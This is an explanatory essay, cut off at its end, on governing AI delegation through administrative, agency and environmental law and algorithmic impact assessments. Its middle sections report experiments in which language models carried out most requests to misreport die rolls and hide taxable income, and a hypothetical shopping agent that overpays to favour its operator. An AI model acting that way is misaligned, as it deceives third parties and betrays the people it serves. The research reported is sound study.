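American administrative law has governed delegation to experts for about a century, because Congress regularly gives power to agencies that know more than it does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on that law for rules about handing governance decisions to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be extremely explicit if it wants the agency to settle a question of major importance. The agency must consider the whole record and give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of later. Before making a rule, it generally has to notify the people concerned and let them comment. These duties help courts supervise experts, because a judge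 can tell whether an agency ignored half the evidence without knowing whether its pollution limit is correct.

On this model, a benefits office might let software calculate payments under a clear statutory formula, but not decide what counts as a disability. Caputo suggests that people should design, or closely direct, the rules for the most serious matters, such as the military's use of autonomous AI. He calls his analysis preliminary, and the law it relies on is changing, since in 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. The model also depends on somebody being able to answer to a court. If software makes the decision, the officials who chose the software must explain the decision, but they may not know the reasons for it.

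### Reasons that everyone can check

Lazar thinks this ignorance can leave an official without authority. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Such power is normally permissible only if the powerful follow proper procedures and have a right to their position. Lazar argues that neither condition is met unless people can check that it is. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables with a program that picks them at random and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. Even if the program did pick her, she can't prove it, so Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority.

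Most writers say that a decision-maker owes an explanation to the person it decides about. Lazar says it owes one mainly to the political community, which authorised its power. A reasonably competent citizen, or a representative acting for citizens, should be able to learn which rules a system applies, what data it was trained on, who approved it and whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result. This doesn't require a personal explanation for every decision.

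In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it had classed as overpaid. A class action revealed that the system relied on averaging people's incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. A claimant who received a notice might have been able to show that the sum was wrong, but showing that the rule itself was wrong required an explanation of the whole system.

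In reply to the objection that people are opaque too, Lazar argues that an institution can explain a decision even if nobody really knows why a caseworker said no. It can show what procedure the caseworker followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike. He believes that operators of automated systems could already provide much the same. If he is right, unexplained decisions are less the fault of machine learning than of agencies and suppliers that keep this information secret or never record it.

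Lazar's argument applies most clearly to governments and to platforms that do a government's work, such as enforcing copyright. He thinks ordinary companies owe less, because the public merely permits their power. A private user like Ana hardly owes the public an explanation of her travel plans, and it is Ben, not the public, who wants to know what happened.

### When the machine is better at it

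Many third parties would happily give up explanations in return for fewer mistakes. A pedestrian, for example, cares mostly about not being hit. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions and AI systems can diagnose better than many doctors. A prejudiced judge may stay on the bench for thirty years, but Caputo adds that once somebody finds a fault in an algorithm, they can often correct it in a way that may be impossible with a person.

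Lazar considers the medical version of this objection, that most patients would choose a treatment nobody can explain over one that doctors can, if it worked better. He replies that medicine is unusual. Researchers can test the treatment in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and both sides want the patient to recover. A claimant and an agency that is trying to cut its budget don't want the same thing. Sometimes nobody can check the prediction, because a court that detains a man never learns what he would have done if it had released him.

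Driverless cars meet these conditions fairly well, because anyone with the records can count collisions, and the manufacturer wants to avoid them too. Benefits decisions meet them much less well. Making fewer errors on average also doesn't settle who suffers from the remaining ones. Caseworkers make different mistakes, so a claimant wrongly refused by one may succeed with another, but a single program is likely to refuse everyone in the same position.

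Delegation can also help other people by committing the delegator in advance. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments on a game in which a group must together pay a target amount into a common fund or risk losing what they have left. Players who programmed agents to play for them kept aiming for the target and seemed less influenced by a bad first round than people playing without agents. But the players ended up with very unequal gains, and most said they would rather play for themselves.

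### Dice, taxes and a dial

So far the comparison has assumed that people would give a machine the same instructions they would give a person, and that both would carry them out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested both assumptions. In the first of their main studies, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so that reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die showed. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and instructed it in one of three ways:

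| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant, without delegating | 95% |
| By a program, after the participant wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By a program, after the participant chose one of three sets of example data | about 50% |
| By a program, after the participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

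A second study, with 801 people, let everyone outside the self-reporting group choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, without having to spell out the lie as they would by writing "if the die shows one, report six".

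The dial had seven positions, and the researchers counted only one as honest, so a person who set it at random would have had about a 14% chance of being counted as honest. That is very close to the actual result of 15%, which may therefore exaggerate how much delegation reduced honesty. Delegation probably did make people less honest, though, because the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead, and even the people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves.

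In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. But the machines complied more often when told to cheat as much as possible. Many of the 975 people recruited as human agents reported honestly despite such instructions, even though they were paid more for following them. Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied with 98% of these requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

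A general warning that dishonesty violates fairness stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but the other three models still usually cheated. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message. To rely on bans this specific, a company would have to foresee every kind of cheating its customers might try.

All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so current models may comply at quite different rates. The results for the dial and the example data should hold for longer, because the programs in those studies were only a few simple rules and people, not the programs, chose to cheat.

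### When a charity pays

Lying about dice took money only from the research budget. In the fourth study, people earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so hiding income took money from a charity. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small gap that could still add up across a whole tax system. The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Across the dice and tax studies, people obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of these instructions, while the models obeyed about 95% with dice and 60% with taxes.

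*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment in which cheating hurt a charity. In it, 600 people gave instructions to agents that included both people and three language models. Delegating to AI harmed the charity more than delegating to people did. Another 300 people, acting as observers, could then pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the cheater's gain in the charity's favour. They flagged worse requests more often, whether the agent was a person or a machine. Since people made worse requests of the machines, observers flagged those more often, and this eliminated the extra harm. The remedy worked because observers could read the instructions, whereas Ben's mother, waiting at the airport, would have had none to flag.

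Delegators may also want something other than money. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments with 5,639 people in total. Participants could choose between a real donation that bought a mosquito net for one child and one that bought vitamin A for seven, or they could delegate the choice. Their own pay didn't depend on what they did. In the first experiment, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another person. In the second, which had larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person.

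Hüholt and Szech think people delegated partly to avoid responsibility. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, more people delegated to the AI but fewer to a person. People who faced a real choice with an AI available also rated AI's ability to make such decisions slightly higher, at 2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63, perhaps to justify using it to themselves. But when participants in the first experiment gave their reasons, 44% of those who chose the AI said it would decide better, and only 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. The children may have lost nothing through this delegation, because the researchers had trained the AI on the choices of people who decided for themselves.

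Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether delegating makes people more selfish. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and the roughly 35% who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. But they had chosen to involve it, so less generous people may have been more likely to do so. By contrast, in July 2026, RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reported first results from a project by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis in which delegating made people more generous when they alone controlled the split, but less cooperative in three games where the outcome depended on both players. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people could secretly let a language model decide for them. They did so about 41% of the time, and average payoffs didn't fall.

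People also delegate selfishly to other people. An earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found that people tend to pick human agents who will give the least away. The evidence that AI makes delegators worse is therefore mixed. It is also thin. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved handing over decisions in a structured way. The stronger finding is that the machines refused less often than people did. Even if people's requests stayed the same, a cheap, always available agent that seldom refuses would carry out more of those that a person would turn down.

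### Records that outsiders can't use

If a human agent's refusal no longer protects third parties, other safeguards must protect them. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents and found that 30 clearly showed effects on third parties, while one clearly showed a way to contest an action. They also looked for safeguards that work earlier. Forty documents clearly described the tools an AI agent could use, and 37 described records of its actions. Only six clearly described a pause before a consequential step, four an independent check of the result, and two a way to undo or repair the damage.

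Developers can therefore often reconstruct what an agent did, but that doesn't help someone who never learns that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an affected person may need only four things: the action that concerned them, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. A full log might expose other people's private data. Making Ana approve every click wouldn't help either, because people soon approve without reading. The agent should pause for her approval before steps that are hard to reverse or that affect somebody else, and cancelling Ben's seat met both conditions.

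The audit can't show how common these safeguards are in real products. Shi and DiFranzo picked documents that developers and researchers had made public and that gave enough detail about how agents run. Forty-six of the 63 were research papers, which have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, and none of them clearly did. Many documents also fell into a middle category, including 40 that mentioned some kind of pause or review without making clear when it happened, so a more generous reader could have produced much higher counts.

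### What a travel agent owes

Agency law already has detailed rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Riedl and Desai compare it with the way computer scientists think about agents and find two large gaps, one of which concerns loyalty. A human agent must act for the benefit of the principal, the person who gave the task. Suppose you ask a shopping agent for something under $500, and it finds the item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The agent has stayed within your limit, and you may never know about the cheaper offer, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Developers train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai argue that none of these quite covers the case. The duty may need some adapting, because the usual danger with human agents is that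 they serve their own interests, while the shopping agent serves the company's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own.

The other gap is that computer scientists usually model two parties, the agent and the principal who sets its goal, while agency law also covers the third party the agent deals with. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Riedl and Desai explain why that third party needs protection. If principals could keep the profitable contracts their agents made and disown the bad ones, nobody could rely on an agent. The law therefore holds principals to a deal if they made it look as though the agent was authorised to make it. An agent who conceals that there is a principal can be sued in the principal's place, and one who exceeds their authority may have to pay for the other side's loss. Riedl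 and Desai want developers to train AI agents to disclose whom they act for. Restaurants could then turn away bots that book tables to resell them, but still accept an agent booking for a real customer.

These rules would help Ben less than they seem to. In agency law, the third party is whoever deals with the agent, which in his case is the airline. Loyalty could make matters worse for him, because an agent loyal to Ana has good reason to take the cheaper fare and owes Ben no such duty. Human agents owe their principals the same loyalty, but they can also feel uneasy about a task and refuse it, as many did in the dice experiments even though it cost them money. A travel agent who noticed Ben's name on the booking would probably have rung him first.

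## How does environmental law decide which projects need public review?

The law can require people to ask before they act. American environmental law has done this since 1 January 1970, when President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). It made federal agencies write down the likely effects of their major projects before going ahead. Most other countries have since adopted some form of environmental impact assessment (EIA).

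An environmental impact assessment (EIA) avoids one difficulty with the all-affected principle, which is that a town planning an incinerator can't list the affected villagers in advance. The EIA requires someone to predict where the smoke would go and publish the prediction, and anyone who is worried can then come forward. These people get a hearing but don't vote, so the town doesn't need to draw up an electorate.

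### From proposal to decision

Suppose the town is in the European Union. The authorities first decide whether the incinerator needs an assessment, a step called screening. An incinerator that will burn more than 100 tonnes of ordinary waste a day always needs one. For a smaller incinerator, an official has to judge whether its effects are likely to be significant.

Scoping then settles what the study must cover. The scope might include soot, lorry traffic and the risk of fire, but leave out what happens to the ash after another company takes it away. This step matters because the developer has little reason to study an effect that nobody asked about.

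The study must also cover alternatives, such as another site, a taller chimney or more recycling. In the EU, the developer only has to describe the reasonable alternatives it studied, while an American agency must consider a reasonable range, including doing nothing. This may be the most useful part of the study for the villagers, since each alternative would change where the smoke goes.

The authority publishes the developer's report and takes comments, for at least 30 days in the EU. It then decides, gives its reasons and explains how it took the comments into account. It may attach conditions, such as a limit on emissions, and should require monitoring if it expects significant harm. American law is weaker on this point, because the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA doesn't require an agency to adopt a plan for reducing the harm it has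 predicted.

### Screening by significance and screening by list

NEPA requires a full study, called an environmental impact statement, for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The word "Federal" excludes many projects. The act doesn't cover a factory on private land that needs no federal money or permit, no matter how much it pollutes, though some states have similar laws.

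Agencies sort their remaining actions into three levels. The lowest is categorical exclusions, which the Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) describe as kinds of action that normally have no significant effect on the environment. Routine maintenance is typical. An agency may use an exclusion without studying the particular case, unless it finds "extraordinary circumstances" such as highly uncertain and potentially significant effects.

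The middle level is a short study called an environmental assessment. Under *42 U.S.C. § 4336*, the part of NEPA that sets the levels of review, an agency must prepare one if no exclusion applies and the agency either foresees no significant effect or doesn't know whether the effect would be significant. An agency that doesn't know therefore starts with a short study rather than a full one. Behimer and Courchesne explain in *NEPA Without CEQ* that the assessment commonly ends with a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the agency's review.

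If the agency expects significant effects, it must write the full statement. The statement covers the project's foreseeable effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would commit irreversibly. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an official estimate that under 1% of reviews were full statements, under 5% were assessments and about 95% were exclusions. So an agency usually decides how much the public will hear about a project when it chooses the level of review.

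*Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), the EU's law on assessments, starts from two lists instead. The first names projects that always need one, including oil refineries, nuclear power stations, motorways and farms with places for more than 3,000 fattening pigs. The second names projects that may need one, such as wind farms, shopping centres, holiday villages and smaller pig farms. For the second list, each member state may set thresholds, examine projects one at a time, or do both. Whichever it chooses, it must take account of the criteria in the directive's third annex, which the EU rewrote in 2014:

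| The project | Its location | Its likely effects |
|---|---|---|
| Size and design of the whole project | Existing and approved land use | Magnitude and spatial extent, such as the area and the number of people |
| Cumulation with other existing or approved projects | Abundance, availability, quality and regenerative capacity of natural resources, including those underground | Nature of the effect |
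| Use of natural resources, especially land, soil, water and biodiversity | Capacity of the natural environment to absorb the effects | Whether it crosses a border |
| Production of waste | | Intensity and complexity |
| Pollution and nuisances | | Probability |
| Risk of relevant major accidents or disasters, including those due to climate change | | Expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility |
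| Risks to human health, for example from polluted water or air | | Cumulation with the effects of other existing or approved projects |
| | | Possibility of effectively reducing it |

On the environment's capacity to absorb effects, officials must pay particular attention to eight kinds of area:

- wetlands, riversides and river mouths
- coasts and the sea
- mountains and forests
- nature reserves and parks
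- areas under national legal protection or in Natura 2000, the EU's network of conservation sites
- areas that already fail EU environmental standards, or that the authorities believe fail them
- densely populated areas
- landscapes and sites of historical, cultural or archaeological importance

The directive gives no weights or formula. An official normally has 90 days to decide whether a project needs an assessment, and must publish the main reasons either way. Steigleder's test for which risks people may impose on others without asking relied on similar considerations. The original 2011 criteria didn't include the possibility of reducing the effect. Its addition helps developers, because including a good enough filter in the design may now spare them the full assessment.

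The EU's highest court, the European Court of Justice, has limited how far governments can rely on thresholds. Ireland used to require assessments of peat extraction only above 50 hectares, whatever the condition of the bog. It had never assessed a peat project, and its bogs were disappearing. In 1999 the court ruled that Ireland could not go by size alone. A small project can do serious damage in a fragile place, and many projects below the limit can do serious damage together. Philosophers raise much the same objection to ignoring risks below a minimum probability.

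A list is harder to argue with than a word like "significantly", so a developer who wants to build a refinery knows whether the project needs review. But lists become outdated. Neither EU list, as amended in 2014, names data centres, so national authorities have had to fit them under headings such as industrial estates. The American test covers new kinds of federal project as soon as they appear, but the agency that applies it may be eager to approve the project. The 1978 rules for all federal agencies, which no longer exist, limited this discretion by listing ten factors to consider when judging significance, including scientific controversy, unknown risks and whether the decision would set a precedent.

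### A hearing at home and abroad

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 makes participation in such decisions a right. The treaty has just under fifty parties, most of them European, including the EU but not the United States. The right belongs to "the public concerned", which means anyone a decision affects or is likely to affect and anyone with an interest in it, regardless of citizenship or residence. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements count automatically, so they can defend a marsh even if nobody lives near it.

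Officials must tell these people about a proposal early, "when all options are open", and let them see the relevant information and comment in writing or at a hearing. Officials must also give them enough time. In a Lithuanian case about a landfill, the committee that monitors compliance found that ten working days was too short to study the documents and prepare. When officials decide, they must take "due account" of what people said and publish their reasons. The committee interprets "due account" to mean that officials must seriously consider every comment but don't have to accept it. The convention also provides for access to the courts.

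Most of these rules apply to projects at fixed sites, such as power stations and chemical works. In 2005 the parties adopted an amendment on genetically modified organisms, which can spread after their release. It requires governments to inform the public early and let people comment before permitting a release, though governments may make exceptions, for example where they already have enough experience with similar organisms.

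Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, if a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across a border, the government responsible must notify the affected country no later than it tells its own public. People in the affected country must get an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of people at home. The two governments then consult, and the responsible government takes the results into account before it decides.

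This duty depends on what "likely" means. In 2013 the British government approved a nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, on the Bristol Channel, without formally notifying its neighbours. It thought an accident bad enough to harm them was too improbable to require notice, and the English courts accepted this in 2014. Two years later the convention's committee found Britain in breach because the government could not rule out such harm, but construction continued. The dispute is the same as the one over Jeb and the falling aircraft parts, except that Britain could have answered its neighbours' complaint by notifying them and holding some meetings.

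None of these laws lets the public veto a project. A government may reject an incinerator because of what it learns from the villagers, but it may also listen to them and build it anyway. Behimer and Courchesne report that no one has ever overturned the substance of an agency's decision under NEPA. The law thus avoids Hansson's "society of stalemates". Whether hearings without a veto change what governments do is an empirical question.

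A few laws give the local government a veto instead. A Swedish municipality can usually refuse to host a nuclear waste store. The United States tried a weaker version for its planned store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The state's governor formally objected in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection within months.

### Who may refuse

The main exception is the principle that some projects on Indigenous peoples' land need their free, prior and informed consent. This means they agree without pressure, before the project starts, and knowing what it would do. Their claim is stronger than a neighbour's because they usually governed the land before the state existed and often depend on it for their food, religion and community life. Anna Stilz argues that firm rights may serve the Navajo better than more votes, and her point applies here.

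The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, from 1989, requires the two dozen or so countries that have ratified it to consult Indigenous peoples "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent", but does not require them to obtain it. Governments normally need consent to relocate an Indigenous people, but if the people refuses, they can still go ahead after following special procedures.

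The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) has wider support but isn't a treaty. It rules out relocating Indigenous peoples or storing hazardous materials on their land without their consent. For mines, dams and other projects, its standard is that governments consult them "in order to obtain" consent. Lawyers disagree over whether that phrase gives Indigenous peoples a right to refuse. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous peoples' rights, argued in 2009 that there was no general veto, but that a project that significantly and directly affects a people's life or territory should presumably not proceed without its agreement.

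In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further. The Saramaka descend from Africans who escaped slavery and settled in the forests of Suriname. They are not indigenous to South America, but the court gave them the same protection as indigenous peoples because they have similar ties to their land. Between 1997 and 2004, Suriname had granted companies logging and mining concessions on that land. The court held that for any such project the state must consult the Saramaka, share the benefits with them and have somebody independent assess the effects. For a large project with a major impact on their territory, the state must also obtain their consent, according to their own customs.

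The court thus required voice for ordinary projects and consent for the largest. Somebody still has to decide which projects count as large, which is another kind of screening. Winning the case didn't give the Saramaka control. When the court reviewed Suriname's compliance in 2013, the state had still not marked out their territory or given them legal title.

Elsewhere, governments have respected local refusals mainly where national law gave them legal weight. In 2013 India's Supreme Court told village assemblies in the Niyamgiri hills, home of the Dongria Kondh people, to consider whether a bauxite mine would violate their religious and community rights. All twelve assemblies rejected the mine, and the environment ministry refused permission the next year. In Guatemala, most of the communities of Sipacapa voted against a gold mine in 2005. The Constitutional Court ruled that the vote wasn't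 binding, and the mine operated until 2017.

Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view of the country's constitution in 2017. The Ktunaxa Nation had opposed a ski resort in a valley where they believe a grizzly bear spirit lives. The court held that the constitution guaranteed them a process but not a particular result. The resort was never built, but only because the developer later gave up its rights in a deal to conserve the valley.

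### American review since 2025

American law has recently moved further from anything like a veto. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved the railway after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, in Colorado, and several environmental groups argued that the statement didn't properly study the extra drilling at one end of the oil's journey or the refining at the other. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision 8–0, with three justices giving narrower reasons.

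The majority told judges to show agencies "substantial deference", including on how far a study should reach and how much detail it needs. A judge should accept an agency's choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness", even if the judge would have chosen differently. The majority also held that an agency need not study the effects of a project that is separate in time or place from the one under review. The board couldn't regulate drilling or refining, so in the court's view it wasn't responsible for them, even though it could foresee them.

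Columbia Law School's commentary *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* argues for reading the ruling narrowly. The board had almost no power to refuse a railway because of its cargo, whereas an agency that leases public land for drilling can consider the later burning of the fuel. The majority also accepted that effects may belong in a study even if they occur far away or much later. The commentary questions the majority's complaint that lawsuits were stifling projects, citing research that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court between 2001 and 2013.

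Even on that reading, the ruling leaves a gap for people at the end of a long chain of decisions. The railway may harm a family living beside a refinery in Louisiana, but the railway's regulator can leave them out of its study because another regulator is responsible for refineries. If the refinery regulator looks only at its own permit, nobody studies the whole chain.

The government-wide rules ended at about the same time. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had issued them in 1978 under an executive order from President Carter. In November 2024 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington said that the council had never had the authority to make binding rules, because an executive order can't create law. President Trump revoked Carter's order when he returned to office in January 2025. The council withdrew its rules that April and made the repeal final on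 8 January 2026.

The act is still in force, as are the changes Congress made to it in 2023. These include limits of one year and 75 pages for a short assessment, and two years and generally 150 pages for a full statement. But each agency now follows its own rules for most of the procedure. The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, finished rewriting its rules in February 2026. It moved most of them from its regulations into a handbook so that it can change them faster.

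The 2023 amendments require the department to invite comments when it announces that it will prepare a full statement, but the new procedures let it choose whether to publish a draft. The old rules required every agency to circulate a draft for comment, which gave the public a chance to see the predicted effects and dispute them. Without a draft, people have to comment before the study exists, so they can raise concerns but can't point out errors in the study, such as an underestimate of traffic.

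The Interior Department also shortened its list of extraordinary circumstances, which can rule out the use of a categorical exclusion. It removed highly controversial environmental effects because, it wrote, people often took the phrase to cover any opposition to a project. It kept the entry for uncertain or unknown risks. The department responded to the suggestion that people might have been relying on the old procedures by saying that no third parties had "cognizable reliance interests" in them, meaning interests the law would recognise.

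Some reviews are now very fast. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agency’s Emergency Approval of Oil Facility Draws Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Eagle County is back in court over Uinta Basin oil, challenging a 14-day emergency review of a site where trucks would transfer oil to trains. The county argues that there is no energy emergency.

### A solar plant that became a data centre

In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management, an Interior Department agency, approved a solar plant on public land near Boulder City, Nevada, after a short environmental assessment under NEPA. The developer, Townsite Solar 2, later asked to build a data centre there instead. Boulder City had already refused to have the data centre on city land, according to Groetzinger's article for a conservation group, *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026). On 26 June 2026 the bureau approved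 the change without a new study or comment period.

The bureau relied on a form that *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026), a note by the law firm Beatty Wozniak, calls a checklist. The form asks whether an earlier study is good enough for a new proposal, and the bureau answered that the data centre was substantially the same as the solar plant. The data centre would have been the first on land the bureau manages. The Boulder City Review's *Judge halts construction of embattled Boulder City data center on public land* reports that it would need 167 megawatts, more than three times the city's peak demand. KTNV's *Environmental groups file federal appeal against data center* reports that opponents calculated construction would take over 560 acre-feet of water, compared with about 25 for the solar plant.

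The city and two environmental groups appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges inside the department. On 1 September the board halted the project while it considered the case. Solis (2026) reports in *Judge halts data center construction on public land* that the board found the appeal likely to succeed because the two projects were not substantially the same. Judge David Gunter noted that the bureau had never analysed the environmental harms of a data centre in any of its documents. The board also objected to the bureau's description of both construction periods as "12 to 18 months", which obscured the fact that the solar plant would have taken 12 months and the data centre 18.

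A few weeks later the bureau asked for the approval to be set aside so that it could reconsider. In October the board sent the project back and confirmed that the data centre needs a separate environmental review, according to News From The States' *Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back* (2026). The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because it came from a panel within the department and the bureau had stopped defending its decision. But the board had reached its view in September, when the bureau still opposed it, and more than a year after *Seven County*. Deference did not settle the matter because it applies to an agency's judgement about how to study a project, and the bureau had not studied this one.

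Opponents have a much harder time challenging a project once an agency has studied it. In March 2026 a federal judge in Nevada upheld the approval of a lithium mine close to an endangered wildflower, finding that the agencies had sufficiently considered the danger to the plant (Bloomberg Law, *Nevada Lithium Mine Approval Survives Environmental Challenge*, 2026).

The bureau had at least 16 more data centre proposals by late October, Groetzinger writes, and was reportedly considering one for 3,700 acres in Idaho. It can approve the Boulder City project again after a proper review. Ethan Blevins of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, told the local paper that the bureau could add to its assessment, hold another comment period and go ahead whatever the city thinks. NEPA doesn't guarantee that comment period. It expressly requires agencies to invite public comments only on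 full environmental impact statements, and the bureau may decide that a short assessment is enough.

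## Which AI systems must be assessed before use, and are the people affected consulted?

In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that American police forces write something like NEPA's environmental impact statement before using software to predict crime. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to all public agencies in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a study of an automated system's likely effects on people, usually done before anyone uses the system.

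Reisman and colleagues cite the example of New Orleans, where the data company Palantir gave the police a crime-prediction system for free. Because the city bought nothing, its council had less reason to notice. The mayor's office let the contract lapse in 2018, after a journalist exposed the arrangement. The researchers wanted agencies to disclose such systems before acquiring them, whether by purchase, grant or gift.

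### What AI Now asked for and what governments took

Under the proposal, an agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and describe each system it used or wanted to use. It would then assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explain how outside researchers could examine it later. The public could comment on all of this. If the agency refused to correct a problem, such as a system missing from its list, people could complain to an oversight body or go to court, and they should be able to stop a system that failed the communities it affected. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

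Which systems an agency must assess depends largely on the definition used. A definition that is too broad would cover spell-checkers, while one that is too narrow could leave out software that allocates school places. Reisman and colleagues note that EU data protection law defines profiling as the evaluation of individuals. An agency that borrowed this definition would miss programs that predict crime by location.

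*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) distinguishes two purposes of an assessment. It should make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and it should leave a record that lawmakers and the public can learn from. Selbst expected companies to weaken the first purpose, because their lawyers and managers tend to turn a vague duty into paperwork that protects the firm. He had more hope for the second, since even a self-serving record may show what a company tested and what it decided to ignore.

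The same year, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, which is more concerned with the word "impact". Assessors usually can't record a harm directly, so they choose something measurable to stand for it, and their choice depends on who can demand answers. For example, an agency might report its error rate when the harm is that claimants go weeks without money. It could then improve the error rate without doing much about the hardship. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues concluded that the people who might be harmed need to help decide what counts as an impact.

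Governments took up the self-assessment but mostly left out the public's part. A New York City task force reported in 2019 without securing a duty to carry out AIAs. Members of Congress have introduced an Algorithmic Accountability Act several times since 2019, but it has never passed. Canada's federal government did adopt an AIA in 2019 and makes departments publish the results, though without a comment period or a special procedure for challenging a bad assessment. Canada's rule and three later ones compare as follows:

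| Rule | Trigger | Who assesses | Must they consult affected people? | What they publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision about a client | The department | No | The final assessment, and an expert review or summary for all but the lowest level | More safeguards, and senior approval at the top two levels |
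| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | A public body, or a private provider of public services, uses most kinds of high-risk system; some banks and insurers are also covered | The organisation using the system | No | Public bodies put a summary in an EU database, but not for policing or migration | They notify a regulator, but need no approval |
| California's privacy regulations | A business replaces human judgement in a significant decision, or handles personal data in certain other risky ways | The business | No | Nothing | The stated goal is to restrict or stop the processing if privacy risks outweigh benefits |
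| Council of Europe convention | An AI system may affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Each country decides | "Where appropriate" | Each country decides | The country considers a pause or ban |

### Thirty points for an unemployment claim

Canada's directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies even if an official makes the final decision, and it covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. But it excludes the tax agency, the armed forces, national security systems and software that only automates a calculation. Australia's Robodebt system averaged people's incomes, and an agency that regarded this as plain arithmetic might have concluded that no assessment was required.

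The department fills in a questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, it has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A system with up to 25% of the risk points is at Level I, and each further quarter raises it one level, up to Level IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 49 risk points, or 29% of the maximum, would start at Level II, but the deduction would bring it just below 25% and move it to Level I.

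Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points for precautions, so a department can earn the 62 points it needs for the deduction without consulting anyone. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should also choose the lowest-scoring option. Not knowing can therefore lower the score, whereas under NEPA it can trigger a short study. But the department must complete the form again before launch, when it should know more.

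Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives an example from unemployment benefits. When new information arrives about a claim, the department may have to recalculate the benefit. It receives about 300,000 such files a year, and the number rose to over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the files where the model predicted no change, with officials checking a random sample, so that staff could concentrate on the rest.

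The system scored 30 points and was therefore at Level I. On an older version of the form, the points came from these answers:

| Subject of the questions | Points |
|---|---|
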